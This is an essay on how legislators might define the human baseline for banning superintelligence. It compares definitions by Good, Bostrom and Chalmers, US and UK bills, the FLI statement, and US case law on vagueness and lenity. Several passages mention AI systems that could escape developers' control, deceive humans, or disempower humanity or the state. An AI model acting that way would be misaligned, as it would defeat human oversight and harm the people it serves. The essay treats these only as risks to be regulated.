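# Choosing the human baseline for a legal definition of superintelligence

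## Why a ban on superintelligence needs a human baseline

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies say they want to build it, and campaigners and legislators now propose to ban it before it is built. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on its development. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by US Congress members Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would impose a ban with prison terms of up to 20 years.

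A ban on superintelligence compares machines with people, and "beyond human" has no legal meaning until the drafters answer five questions. Must the machine surpass an ordinary adult, or the best living person in each field, such as mathematics or negotiation? Must it surpass one person, a hospital, a government, or everyone working together? May the people use only pencil and paper, or also a search engine or another AI system? Does the law compare the machine with people as they were in a year named in the statute, or as they are on the day of the test? Is matching them enough, or must the machine outperform them by a wide margin?

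Together the answers make up the human baseline, the human performance against which a legal definition measures an AI system. The baseline sets the trigger point, the level of capability at which a system first meets the definition. Small differences in wording can move the trigger point. Sanders and Casar's summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance, while a statement from Sanders' office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, describes systems that "surpass human intelligence". A system exactly as good as people would meet the first description but not the second.

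The chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but nobody proposes to outlaw chess computers, so most definitions of superintelligence require a machine to outperform humans in nearly every field. This requirement is separate from the five questions, which are about the people the machine is compared with.

Loose wording does little harm in philosophy, but it can invalidate a criminal statute. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, lists precision among the requirements for legal definitions in EU and US law. Under the American vagueness doctrine, which he illustrates with a 1926 Supreme Court judgment, a statute violates due process if people of common intelligence have to guess at its meaning. The EU principle of legal certainty has a similar effect. Schuett concluded that existing definitions of AI are not precise enough, partly because many of them compare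 machines with human intelligence, and scholars do not agree on what human intelligence is. This problem is worse for superintelligence, which is defined almost entirely by comparison with humans.

A drafter can avoid part of the difficulty by leaving out the word "intelligence" and comparing results on named tasks, so that a court needs no theory of the mind. The court still needs to know whose results to compare with the system's, and those results must be readily available. Schuett points out that no court could stage a Turing test every time it had to decide whether a system was AI. A baseline that required a new panel of experts for each trial would be no more practical.

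### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but doesn't necessarily surpass the best of them. Superintelligence surpasses humans, though writers differ widely on how capable an AI must be to qualify as either.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), a philosophical analysis of runaway machine intelligence, defines three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. By these definitions, a machine could be more intelligent than everyone alive and still fall well short of superintelligence. Chalmers acknowledged that the scale assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems.

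*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as a system with roughly the intelligence of the median human, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. The paper sets the bar for ASI that high to avoid the complications of telling individuals and collectives apart. It can leave the thresholds vague because it treats intelligence as a continuum, on a hypothetical scale that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks. This vagueness matters little for research on the path from AGI to ASI, but a prosecutor enforcing a ban has to establish whether a particular machine was above the threshold on a particular day.

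The two most natural readings of "smarter than humans" set different baselines, one gifted person and a large organisation of experts. Chalmers' mouse comparison also requires a margin above the human baseline, which neither reading does.

### What Good and Bostrom left open

The oldest standard definition comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is fairly definite on two of the five questions. The machine must surpass the cleverest people at whatever they do best, and by a large margin. "Any man" also suggests comparing the machine with one person at a time, though Good did not say so outright. He did not mention tools or a date.

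Good picked this baseline, rather than an ordinary adult, because his argument requires a machine that is better at designing machines than the people who design them. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But people design computers in teams, and a machine that outperformed every individual engineer might still do worse than the laboratory that employs them all. Strictly, then, the argument requires a machine that outperforms such teams, which Good's wording does not guarantee.

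It is easier to understand why Good didn't specify a date for the human baseline. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. He may have seen no reason to ask whether the humans in the comparison would change in so short a time.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined superintelligence more than once, and his definitions do not compare it with the same people. The best known, from *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to augment human thought, still quotes it as the typical account. The definition sets a large margin across nearly all domains, but "humans" could mean typical humans, the best humans or humans working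 together.

Sixteen years earlier, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) gave a more specific definition. He required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among them. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. The definition compares a machine with individual brains, so a machine could meet it and still be worse at science than the scientific community, though Bostrom did not draw this conclusion.

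In a lecture, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes Bostrom on intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" and notes that Bostrom concedes the definition is vague. "Current" is the only hint of a date in any of these definitions, and in a statute it could refer to either the day the legislature voted or the day the regulator ran the test.

Recent policy writing is not much more precise. The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", but the executive summary describes superintelligent AI as merely "surpassing humans in nearly every domain". *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), an article on legal personality, describes an intellect whose capacities exceed those of "humans" in almost all meaningful fields. None of these definitions was written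 for a criminal offence, so their gaps are hardly a fault, but a legislator who copies a definition from the literature will copy its gaps as well.

### Banning too much, or banning too late

A badly chosen baseline can make the definition cover cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate, or miss cases that it should cover. Schuett calls these problems over-inclusiveness and under-inclusiveness.

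A low baseline extends the ban to systems that some of its supporters never meant to cover. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the Sanders–Casar announcement came on the day OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If "match or exceed human cognitive performance" refers to the median adult, Brockman came close to saying that Astra meets the definition, and a ban on a future danger becomes a ban on a product already on sale. Whether that is an error depends on what the legislature was trying to prevent. Supporters who want to halt advanced AI altogether would welcome the wider reach, while those who wanted a narrow ban on machines beyond human control would consider it a mistake.

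A high baseline can make a ban apply too late. A regulator can compare a machine with people only after somebody has built it. If a system can escape its developers' control or help someone seize power before it reaches the baseline, it remains lawful until it does reach it. By then the harm may already have happened, so even a precise definition could fail to prevent it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely wait for an AI to demonstrate that ability, so the treaty also regulates AI well below that level. It covers precursor steps, prohibits training runs above a fixed amount of computation, and presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach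 of its limits is aiming at superintelligence. In practice, the treaty relies mainly on the computing limit.

It is hard to see how a ban on superintelligence could avoid a human baseline entirely, though the baseline may appear in the reasons for the rule and not in its text. Schuett recommends that lawmakers define the scope of AI rules by techniques, applications and specific capabilities, which gives some support to a ban without one. A ban could instead set a computing limit, but that limit is a proxy for what a system can do. Somebody has to choose the number, and the obvious way to defend it is to say what systems above it could do that people cannot. Developers who learn to get more out of each unit of computation can also build equally capable systems under the limit, and then the regulator has to assess what the machine can do.

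A baseline that is too high may be harder to correct than one that is too low. A legislature can raise a low baseline, but by then the ban will have stopped useful work and perhaps sent people to prison for it. If the baseline is too high and the danger is real, there may be no chance to lower it. How much this difference should matter depends on how likely one thinks the danger is, and defining superintelligence cannot settle that.

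### One system at four baselines

A hypothetical case shows how far the choice of people for the human baseline can move the point at which the law applies. Suppose a developer releases four successive versions of a system, and a regulator tests each version on the same 100 cognitive tasks. The law applies once a version beats the human baseline on at least 90 of them, by any margin. The people in the comparison may use books and ordinary software but no AI, and their performance is that of the year the law passed. These conditions stay the same throughout the example, and only the choice of people changes.

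| Human baseline | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Ban first applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human: the median adult | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | Version 1 |
| Best human: the strongest individual at each task | 40 | 71 | 92 | 99 | Version 3 |
| Group: an expert team with a month for each task | 15 | 44 | 78 | 94 | Version 4 |
| Humanity-wide: all humans acting together | 1 | 6 | 20 | 45 | None of the four |

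Whether the ban covers Version 3 depends on the human baseline, even though its abilities don't change. With the median adult as the baseline, the ban began two releases earlier. Version 3 has just crossed the line set by the best individuals, but it is 12 tasks short of the line for the expert team and far short of the line for humanity as a whole.

If Version 3 is also the first release that can escape its developer's control, the ordinary-human baseline bans two harmless products and the group baseline leaves Version 3 lawful. The best-human baseline appears to draw the line in the right place, but only because the example makes Version 3 the first dangerous release. If Version 2 were the first, the best-human baseline would also leave a dangerous release lawful. The scores measure how the machine compares with people, and the abilities that make a machine dangerous may not increase at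 the same rate as those scores.

The other questions also affect when the ban applies. If the median adult may consult Version 1 during the test, the adult can submit the machine's own answer on many tasks. Version 1 then ties on tasks it used to win, its score of 93 falls sharply, and the ban no longer applies to it. If the definition says "match or exceed" instead of "beat", ties count, and the same machine may well be banned again.

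How much the choice of baseline matters depends on how long AI takes to get from doing most jobs as well as a typical human to superintelligence. Bostrom expected this interval to be short, and wrote in his 2014 book that the train "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station". The researchers whose survey answers he reported were less sure. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance that it would take two years or less and a 75% chance that it would take thirty or less. Bostrom warned that the samples were small and the opinions unreliable, and the figures are now more than a decade old. If the interval is thirty years, the choice between the top and bottom rows of the table determines whether a generation of products is legal. If it is a few months, a legislature that waits for an accurate trigger may have no time to enforce it, so it has a reason to accept one that is too low.

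## The human baseline in bills and public statements

Legislators in the United States and Britain have introduced at least three bills that define superintelligence, and two of them would ban it. None of the three specifies which humans a machine would have to surpass.

### From a testing programme to a criminal ban

The earliest is S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as a system that has three characteristics or can easily be modified to have all three. The system must be able to work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, must "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", and must have the potential to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly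 get around human control.

Only the second characteristic involves a human baseline, and it uses "human" as an adjective without indicating how capable a human it means. The adjective can refer to a typical person, as in "human walking speed", or to the most capable people, as in "the limits of human endurance", which only a few athletes reach. The bill's preamble refers to AI advancing toward "human-level capabilities", which suggests that the drafters had parity in mind. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, another American bill defines AGI by almost the same test, matching or exceeding human intelligence across most cognitive tasks.

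The other two characteristics make a low baseline less of a problem. A chatbot that equals the median adult at most tasks is not superintelligent under S. 2938 if it can't stay on task for more than an hour without supervision. The self-modification requirement excludes fewer systems than it seems to, since a system need only "potentially" have a capacity that could "plausibly" defeat oversight.

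S. 2938 also does not ban anything based on this definition. Anyone developing a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a federal testing programme, and a developer who refused would pay at least $1 million a day. Officials would report to Congress on how close the tested systems were to superintelligence and propose ways to prevent it, possibly including nationalisation. A rough definition is good enough for that purpose, because officials could report that a system outperformed most adults but few specialists, and Congress could decide what to do.

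Sanders and Casar reused much of the definition in S. 2938 for a law with prison sentences. Their summary, released on 3 September 2026, repeats "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and the clause about easy modification. It leaves out long autonomous operation and self-modification, and it replaces "most domains or tasks" with "a broad range of domains or tasks". A machine could match people across a broad range of tasks, such as translation, programming, tax advice and reading X-rays, and still fail at most of what people do. The summary adds a second test, the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, but a system has to meet only one of the two. Someone could therefore go to prison over a system that meets only the performance test, without the qualifications in S. 2938.

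The sponsors had narrowed the test by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September. In their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the test covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". This wording no longer includes AI that only matches humans, and it restores the word "most". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the published bill text in similar terms, as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

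These are improvements, but they don't settle whose performance counts. In the earlier example of four successive releases, the law required a machine to beat the baseline on 90 of 100 tasks. If the threshold is instead "most" tasks, meaning more than half, the ban applies to Version 1 if the baseline is the median adult, to Version 2 if it is the best individual at each task, to Version 3 if it is an expert team, and to none of the four if it is humanity as a whole. In an interview reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Sanders spoke of a machine "smarter than human beings", which does not resolve the question.

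The bill's alternative test, whether a system can destroy or disempower humanity, has a different baseline. That baseline seems to be all of humanity, since the system would have to overcome everyone's resistance, but the ability to defeat one state may be enough because the release adds "including by overthrowing the federal government". The earlier summary of 3 September was broader and included "undermining" the US government, which a successful disinformation campaign might do.

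Other parts of the bill need no human baseline. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. S. 2938 treats self-modification as part of superintelligence, while this bill treats it as a precursor. If the capacity to deceive only means being able to produce a convincing lie, current chatbots already have it, and the precursor ban would apply long before any dispute about the human baseline arose.

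According to Stan, the bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. During the pause, prosecutors could rely on the computing figure in most cases. The human baseline would matter more afterwards, because it would separate systems the department could license from those nobody could lawfully build.

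### Britain's test of defeating the state

Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill defines superintelligence by the threat a system poses to national security, rather than by comparing cognitive performance. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* quotes almost identical wording from the bill that Sobel introduced.

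This amounts to a group baseline, with the institutions of the British state as the group. Its great advantage is that it measures something close to the danger. A system that proves theorems better than any mathematician but could not threaten the country falls outside the definition. Courts also don't have to determine how well the median adult negotiates or writes poetry.

The definition also covers machines that few people would call superintelligent. An AI system built only to disable military communications could meet it without being able to summarise a newspaper article. The five verbs describe very different achievements. Smugglers who use AI to avoid police patrols, for example, have circumvented an authority but hardly neutralised it. Only the requirement of serious damage to national security excludes such cases. It is unclear whether a machine must be able to defeat all four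 authorities or only one.

Like the draft treaty discussed earlier, the draft bill applies before any machine reaches this level. It also regulates "precursor skills", including carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Developing superintelligence, intentionally or with reckless disregard of the risk, carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Work designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as facilitating that development, and automating AI research is a separate offence with the same maximum sentence. A prosecutor could therefore bring a case without proving that any machine had beaten the police or the army.

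Under the draft, an improvement is "material" if a hypothetical person with expertise in evaluating AI would consider it so. This person assesses the machine but is not compared with it, so this human standard does not add another human baseline.

ControlAI's public description of superintelligence sets a higher threshold than its bill does. In the op-ed *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's Miotti describes swarms of AI systems "powerful enough to outcompete humanity". The bill would ban a machine that could defeat the British state, even though that machine might still lose to the rest of the world.

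The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill is due for a second reading on 13 November 2026. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it is likely to make little progress without government backing, and the government has also rejected a "kill switch" for AI models.

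### Two meanings of "all humans"

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, first published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition in a single sentence that does not define superintelligence. The definition is in the context paragraph above it, where the Future of Life Institute refers to superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". The release drops "significantly" and reduces "essentially all" to "most". A machine slightly better than everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would therefore be superintelligent under the release's definition but not the Statement's.

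Some signatories quoted in the release described other thresholds. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned of systems that could surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks" within a few years. That is a much lower threshold, though he did not offer it as a definition. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be a power we could neither understand nor control. His claim is about control and does not compare the system's abilities with those of humans.

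People can sign a petition without agreeing on the details, but legislators copy from petitions. The March 2026 draft of a data centre bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the Statement's call for a prohibition. The Statement defines superintelligence in a separate context paragraph, so a later bill that turned only the quoted sentence into an offence would not define the term.

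Even with the definition attached, "all humans" is ambiguous. It can mean each human individually, as in "She outran all her classmates", or all humans together, as in "All her classmates lifted the piano". On the first reading, a machine must outperform the best individual. On the second, it must outperform everyone working together, with institutions, division of labour and the chance to correct one another's mistakes.

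"Most" is also ambiguous. Suppose there are 100 people and 100 tasks. Each person scores 95 at one task, a different one for each person, and 50 at all the others. A machine scores 90 at every task.

- Taking people one at a time, the machine beats every person at 99 of the 100 tasks, so it outperforms each human at most tasks.
- Taking tasks one at a time, there is always a specialist who scores 95, so the machine doesn't beat everybody at a single task.
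- If the machine improves to 97, it beats every individual at every task. But if people can reach 99 by working together, it still does not outperform all humans collectively.

A ban on machines that outperform "all humans at most cognitive tasks" could therefore apply at 90, at 97 or only above 99. Most readers would probably take "all humans" to mean each human separately, because that is how people usually talk about outperforming others. The Statement's references to human disempowerment and extinction somewhat support the collective reading, since people would resist those threats together. A drafter could avoid the ambiguity by writing "the best individual at each task" or "all humans acting together".

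The White House has begun to use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that in September 2026 President Trump said government documents would replace "artificial" with "super", because "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. A week later he and six technology executives signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The commitments the Associated Press described, including internal controls and an external auditor, do not depend on a comparison with humans. The accord's title seems to follow Trump's usage.

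### The wording against the five questions

The table compares the definitions on the five questions. Sanders and Casar's bill has two rows for its performance test because the test's wording changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction.

| Text | Ordinary or best people? | One person or many? | May they use AI? | People of what date? | Match or exceed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
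| S. 2938 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Match |
| Sanders–Casar, 3 September | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Match |
| Sanders–Casar, 23 September | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Exceed |
| Sanders–Casar, alternative test | Does not arise | Humanity, or perhaps one government | Not stated | Not stated | Able to destroy or disempower |
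| UK bill | Does not arise | State institutions | Not stated | Not stated | Able to cause serious damage to national security |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | The best, if each person counts separately | Ambiguous | Not stated | Not stated | Exceed significantly |
| Press release for the Statement | The best, if each person counts separately | Ambiguous | Not stated | Not stated | Exceed |

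The tests based on defeating institutions come closest to settling which tools the human baseline includes and what date it refers to. An army or a police force resists with whatever equipment it has, including AI, so the natural comparison is with the institution as it operates at the time. The phrase "human cognitive performance" leaves both questions open, so a developer could argue either way.

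### What a court would do with "human"

Suppose Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill without defining "human," and prosecutors charged a developer whose system outperformed most adults but not the best specialists. An American court would start with the ordinary meaning of the words. In *Perrin v. United States* (1979), the Supreme Court held that "bribery" in a 1961 statute included bribing a private company's employee. Congress had not defined the word, so the Court looked to what people commonly meant by it when the statute passed.

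Ordinary meaning is less helpful here, because the median adult and the best mathematician are both human in the dictionary sense. A judge would have to decide which of them the machine must beat from the rest of the definition, and perhaps from the term that Congress was defining. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors charged a woman under a law against chemical weapons for spreading irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and letterbox. The statutory definition was broad enough to include what she did, but the Court rejected the charge, partly because nobody would ordinarily call those chemicals a chemical weapon. A developer could similarly argue that nobody would call a machine superintelligent merely for beating the median adult. The prosecution would answer that Congress wrote "human" and could easily have written "the best humans".

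The law must also give people fair notice of what it forbids. In the classic case, *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a man had a stolen aeroplane flown across state lines. The statute covered stolen cars, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". The Court overturned his conviction because "vehicle", in everyday speech, suggested something that travels on land. An AI company would have a narrower complaint than McBoyle's, because it would know that the ban was aimed at businesses like its own. But it could test its system every week and still not know which human score made further training a crime.

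Under the vagueness doctrine, a court can strike down a law that gives no fair notice or leaves police and judges to make up the standard. The 1926 judgment mentioned by Schuett, *Connally v. General Construction Co.*, involved a problem much like that of the human baseline. An Oklahoma law made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the locality. Workers there earned a range of wages, depending on the job, the worker's efficiency and the date. The law did not specify whether the current rate was the lowest wage, the highest or something in between, and the Court held it void. "Human cognitive performance" also refers to a range, and nothing in the phrase shows which point in that range is the legal limit.

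*Johnson v. United States* (2015) supports the same conclusion. The Court struck down a clause that increased sentences for offenders with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply it, judges had to imagine the ordinary case of a crime, such as burglary, and decide whether that imagined case was risky enough. A judge applying the performance test would have to imagine a representative human and decide whether the machine was better in enough domains. The government could point out that the Court in *Johnson* accepted laws that apply an imprecise standard to real conduct, and that the machine's test results are real, but the human it is compared with might still be imaginary.

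The government could also cite *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), in which the Court explained that it tolerates more vagueness in economic regulation, because businesses can study the rules in advance, and that requiring proof of knowledge can make a law less vague. AI companies have lawyers and run extensive tests. But the Court also said that laws with criminal penalties must be clearer, and 20 years in prison is a severe penalty.

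Courts also prefer to narrow a vague statute if they can. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court saved a fraud law about depriving others of "honest services" by limiting it to bribes and kickbacks. A judge might likewise save the ban by reading "human" as "the best individual at each task". This seems more likely than striking down the whole ban, and the court would then be choosing the baseline after the developer had built the machine.

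The rule of lenity would influence that choice. If serious doubt remains about what a criminal statute means, courts read it in the defendant's favor. *United States v. Santos* (2008) concerned whether the "proceeds" of crime in a money-laundering law meant receipts or profits. Four justices relied on lenity to choose profits, the narrower meaning, and a fifth agreed with the result on more limited grounds. Congress amended the law the next year to include gross receipts.

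A higher human baseline makes a ban on superintelligence narrower, so a defendant would ask the court to compare the machine with the best individuals, or even with all humans acting together. The rule of lenity would not guarantee that the defendant wins. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court said that lenity does not apply merely because a word has more than one possible meaning, and held that a man with a gun in his glove compartment was "carrying" it. A judge would also hesitate to choose a baseline so high that the ban might never apply. But the best-human baseline is a reasonable reading of "human cognitive performance", and a court with real doubts could well adopt it.

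The effect could extend beyond criminal trials. In *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004), a deportation case, the Court explained that a statute with both criminal and civil uses must have the same meaning in both, so lenity applies to it in civil cases too. If a court raised the baseline to protect a developer from prison, the Department of Artificial Intelligence would probably have to use the higher baseline when ordering a company to shut down a system. The 20-year sentence is meant to make the ban more effective, but if "human" is left undefined, the sentence could delay the point at which the ban applies. Congress could avoid this by defining the baseline, or by writing separate definitions for shutdown orders and crimes.

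## Ordinary people as the baseline, and the line between AGI and superintelligence

The lowest baseline a legislature could reasonably choose is the ordinary person, meaning the median adult or a typical competent worker. The main argument for this baseline is that the ban would apply to machines well short of what most people call superintelligence. Good's intelligence explosion begins when machines become better than people at designing machines. The median adult can't design an AI system, so a ban that applies once a machine equals the median adult should stop development while human researchers are still much better than the machine at AI research. A ban that uses the best researchers as its baseline would apply only once the machine could already do their jobs.

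Ordinary people are also easy to test. A regulator could recruit a thousand adults through a polling company and have their scores within weeks, and a developer could run the same test before training its next model. The median score is more stable than the top score, because adding one exceptional person to a sample can raise the top score a great deal but barely moves the median. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI with people, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) considered requiring a system to reach the highest human score in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

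Judges' experience of reasoning about ordinary people is weaker support for using them as the baseline than it seems, because it comes from applying standards of conduct, not from measuring averages. Negligence law asks what a reasonable person would have done, and a British driver is guilty of dangerous driving if they fall far below the standard of a competent and careful driver. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one, although she could hardly have met it. Long experience of deciding how carefully people ought to behave gives judges no special knowledge of how well the median adult solves equations.

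### The percentile ladder

The best-known scale for grading AI against human percentiles comes from *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper usually called "Levels of AGI". The scale has five levels above Level 0, which is software without AI.

| Level | Performance required | Name for a general system |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Emerging AGI |
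| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Competent AGI |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Expert AGI |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Virtuoso AGI |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | Artificial superintelligence |

A general system has to reach the threshold on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging overall. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) still put the systems of about 2024 at Level 1. Both ratings are older than the models now on sale, and they are approximate because the standard set of tests that the scale requires did not exist.

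Morris and colleagues considered Competent AGI (Level 2) the best match for many existing definitions of AGI. They placed OpenAI's definition, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, at Virtuoso (Level 4). They reserved the term superintelligence for Level 5, so a ban on systems that "match or exceed" ordinary skilled people would start three levels below superintelligence.

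In his newsletter Import AI (2023), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that people who need to define AGI in policy could point to this scale, because it rests on rough human performance, which is measurable. Legislators would then not have to invent a scale, but they would still have to choose a level and decide who counts as a skilled adult.

### The median adult and the median skilled adult

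Above Level 1, the percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, which makes a large difference to the baseline. For writing in English, for example, Morris and colleagues include only adults who are literate and fluent in English.

Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen adults try to translate a page of Portuguese into English, and only 40 of them can read both languages. The other 960 score zero, so the median adult scores zero. The median skilled adult, meaning the median of the 40, scores perhaps 75 out of 100. A machine that gets a few sentences right and scores 10 outscores 96% of the adults, but it may still be worse than all 40 who can read both languages.

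Many professional skills are like Portuguese in that fewer than half of adults have them. Most adults can't read an X-ray, write a computer program or draft a patent, so a barely competent machine can beat the median adult at those tasks. If a regulator filled the test with professional tasks, very modest systems would meet the definition. The same systems might fail a test of everyday tasks, such as following a conversation in a noisy room or remembering what a colleague asked for last week.

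The two baselines are easy to confuse. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, meaning at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults. *What is AI superintelligence?* (Salim, 2024), which explains the same scale to general readers, suggested that DALL-E might be Virtuoso, because 99% of humans could not draw or paint the images it produces. But most of that 99% can't draw well, and the scale compares systems only with skilled people.

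One problem with the skilled baseline is that it is not very ordinary. Each task has a different group of skilled adults, and nobody belongs to more than a few of them. A machine that equals the median translator, the median radiologist and the median patent lawyer has a range that no human has, even if it is only Competent on the scale. For rare skills, the median practitioner may be among the best in the world in their field. For example, few people can follow the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in detail, and the median person among them is an outstanding mathematician.

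By 2026 some of the same researchers, including Morris, had chosen a different group. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly equivalent to an American high-school diploma. This sample includes people who lack a particular skill and excludes those who left school early. Lacking a skill matters less in their tests, because the tests measure ten faculties that all adults have to some degree, such as attention, memory and reasoning. For a ban on superintelligence, this is probably the most workable version of the ordinary-human baseline, since a statute can define the group in a sentence and a regulator can recruit it.

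### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard somewhat higher, defining AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of ability tests. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and counts a system that scores 100% as an AGI.

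GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, such as the ending of a story that someone told it the day before. These scores show how uneven a system's abilities can be when people start to compare it with an adult, though they don't show what current systems can do, because OpenAI has since released stronger models.

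Hendrycks and colleagues set a more demanding standard than "well-educated" suggests. They explain that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the tests, and that a college degree would not be enough. The sample questions cover calculus, the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many graduates would miss at least one of these, so a court that took "well-educated adult" to mean a typical graduate would set a lower baseline than the paper does.

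*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, rates the definition highly for naming its comparison group precisely, but notes that it does not specify whether a system passes if it performs well only when prompted. A developer in court would surely argue that a machine that waits for instructions does not match an adult who works without them.

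The number of abilities a system must match can matter as much as the choice of people. Under the performance test in S. 2938, the Senate bill on AI testing, a system must match or exceed humans across "most domains or tasks". If a court treated the ten abilities as the domains and full marks as matching a human, GPT-5 would fail, because it matched the well-educated adult in only two. A system with full marks in six abilities and zero in the other four would pass, even though its total of 60% would be only three points higher than GPT-5's and it would be far from AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it.

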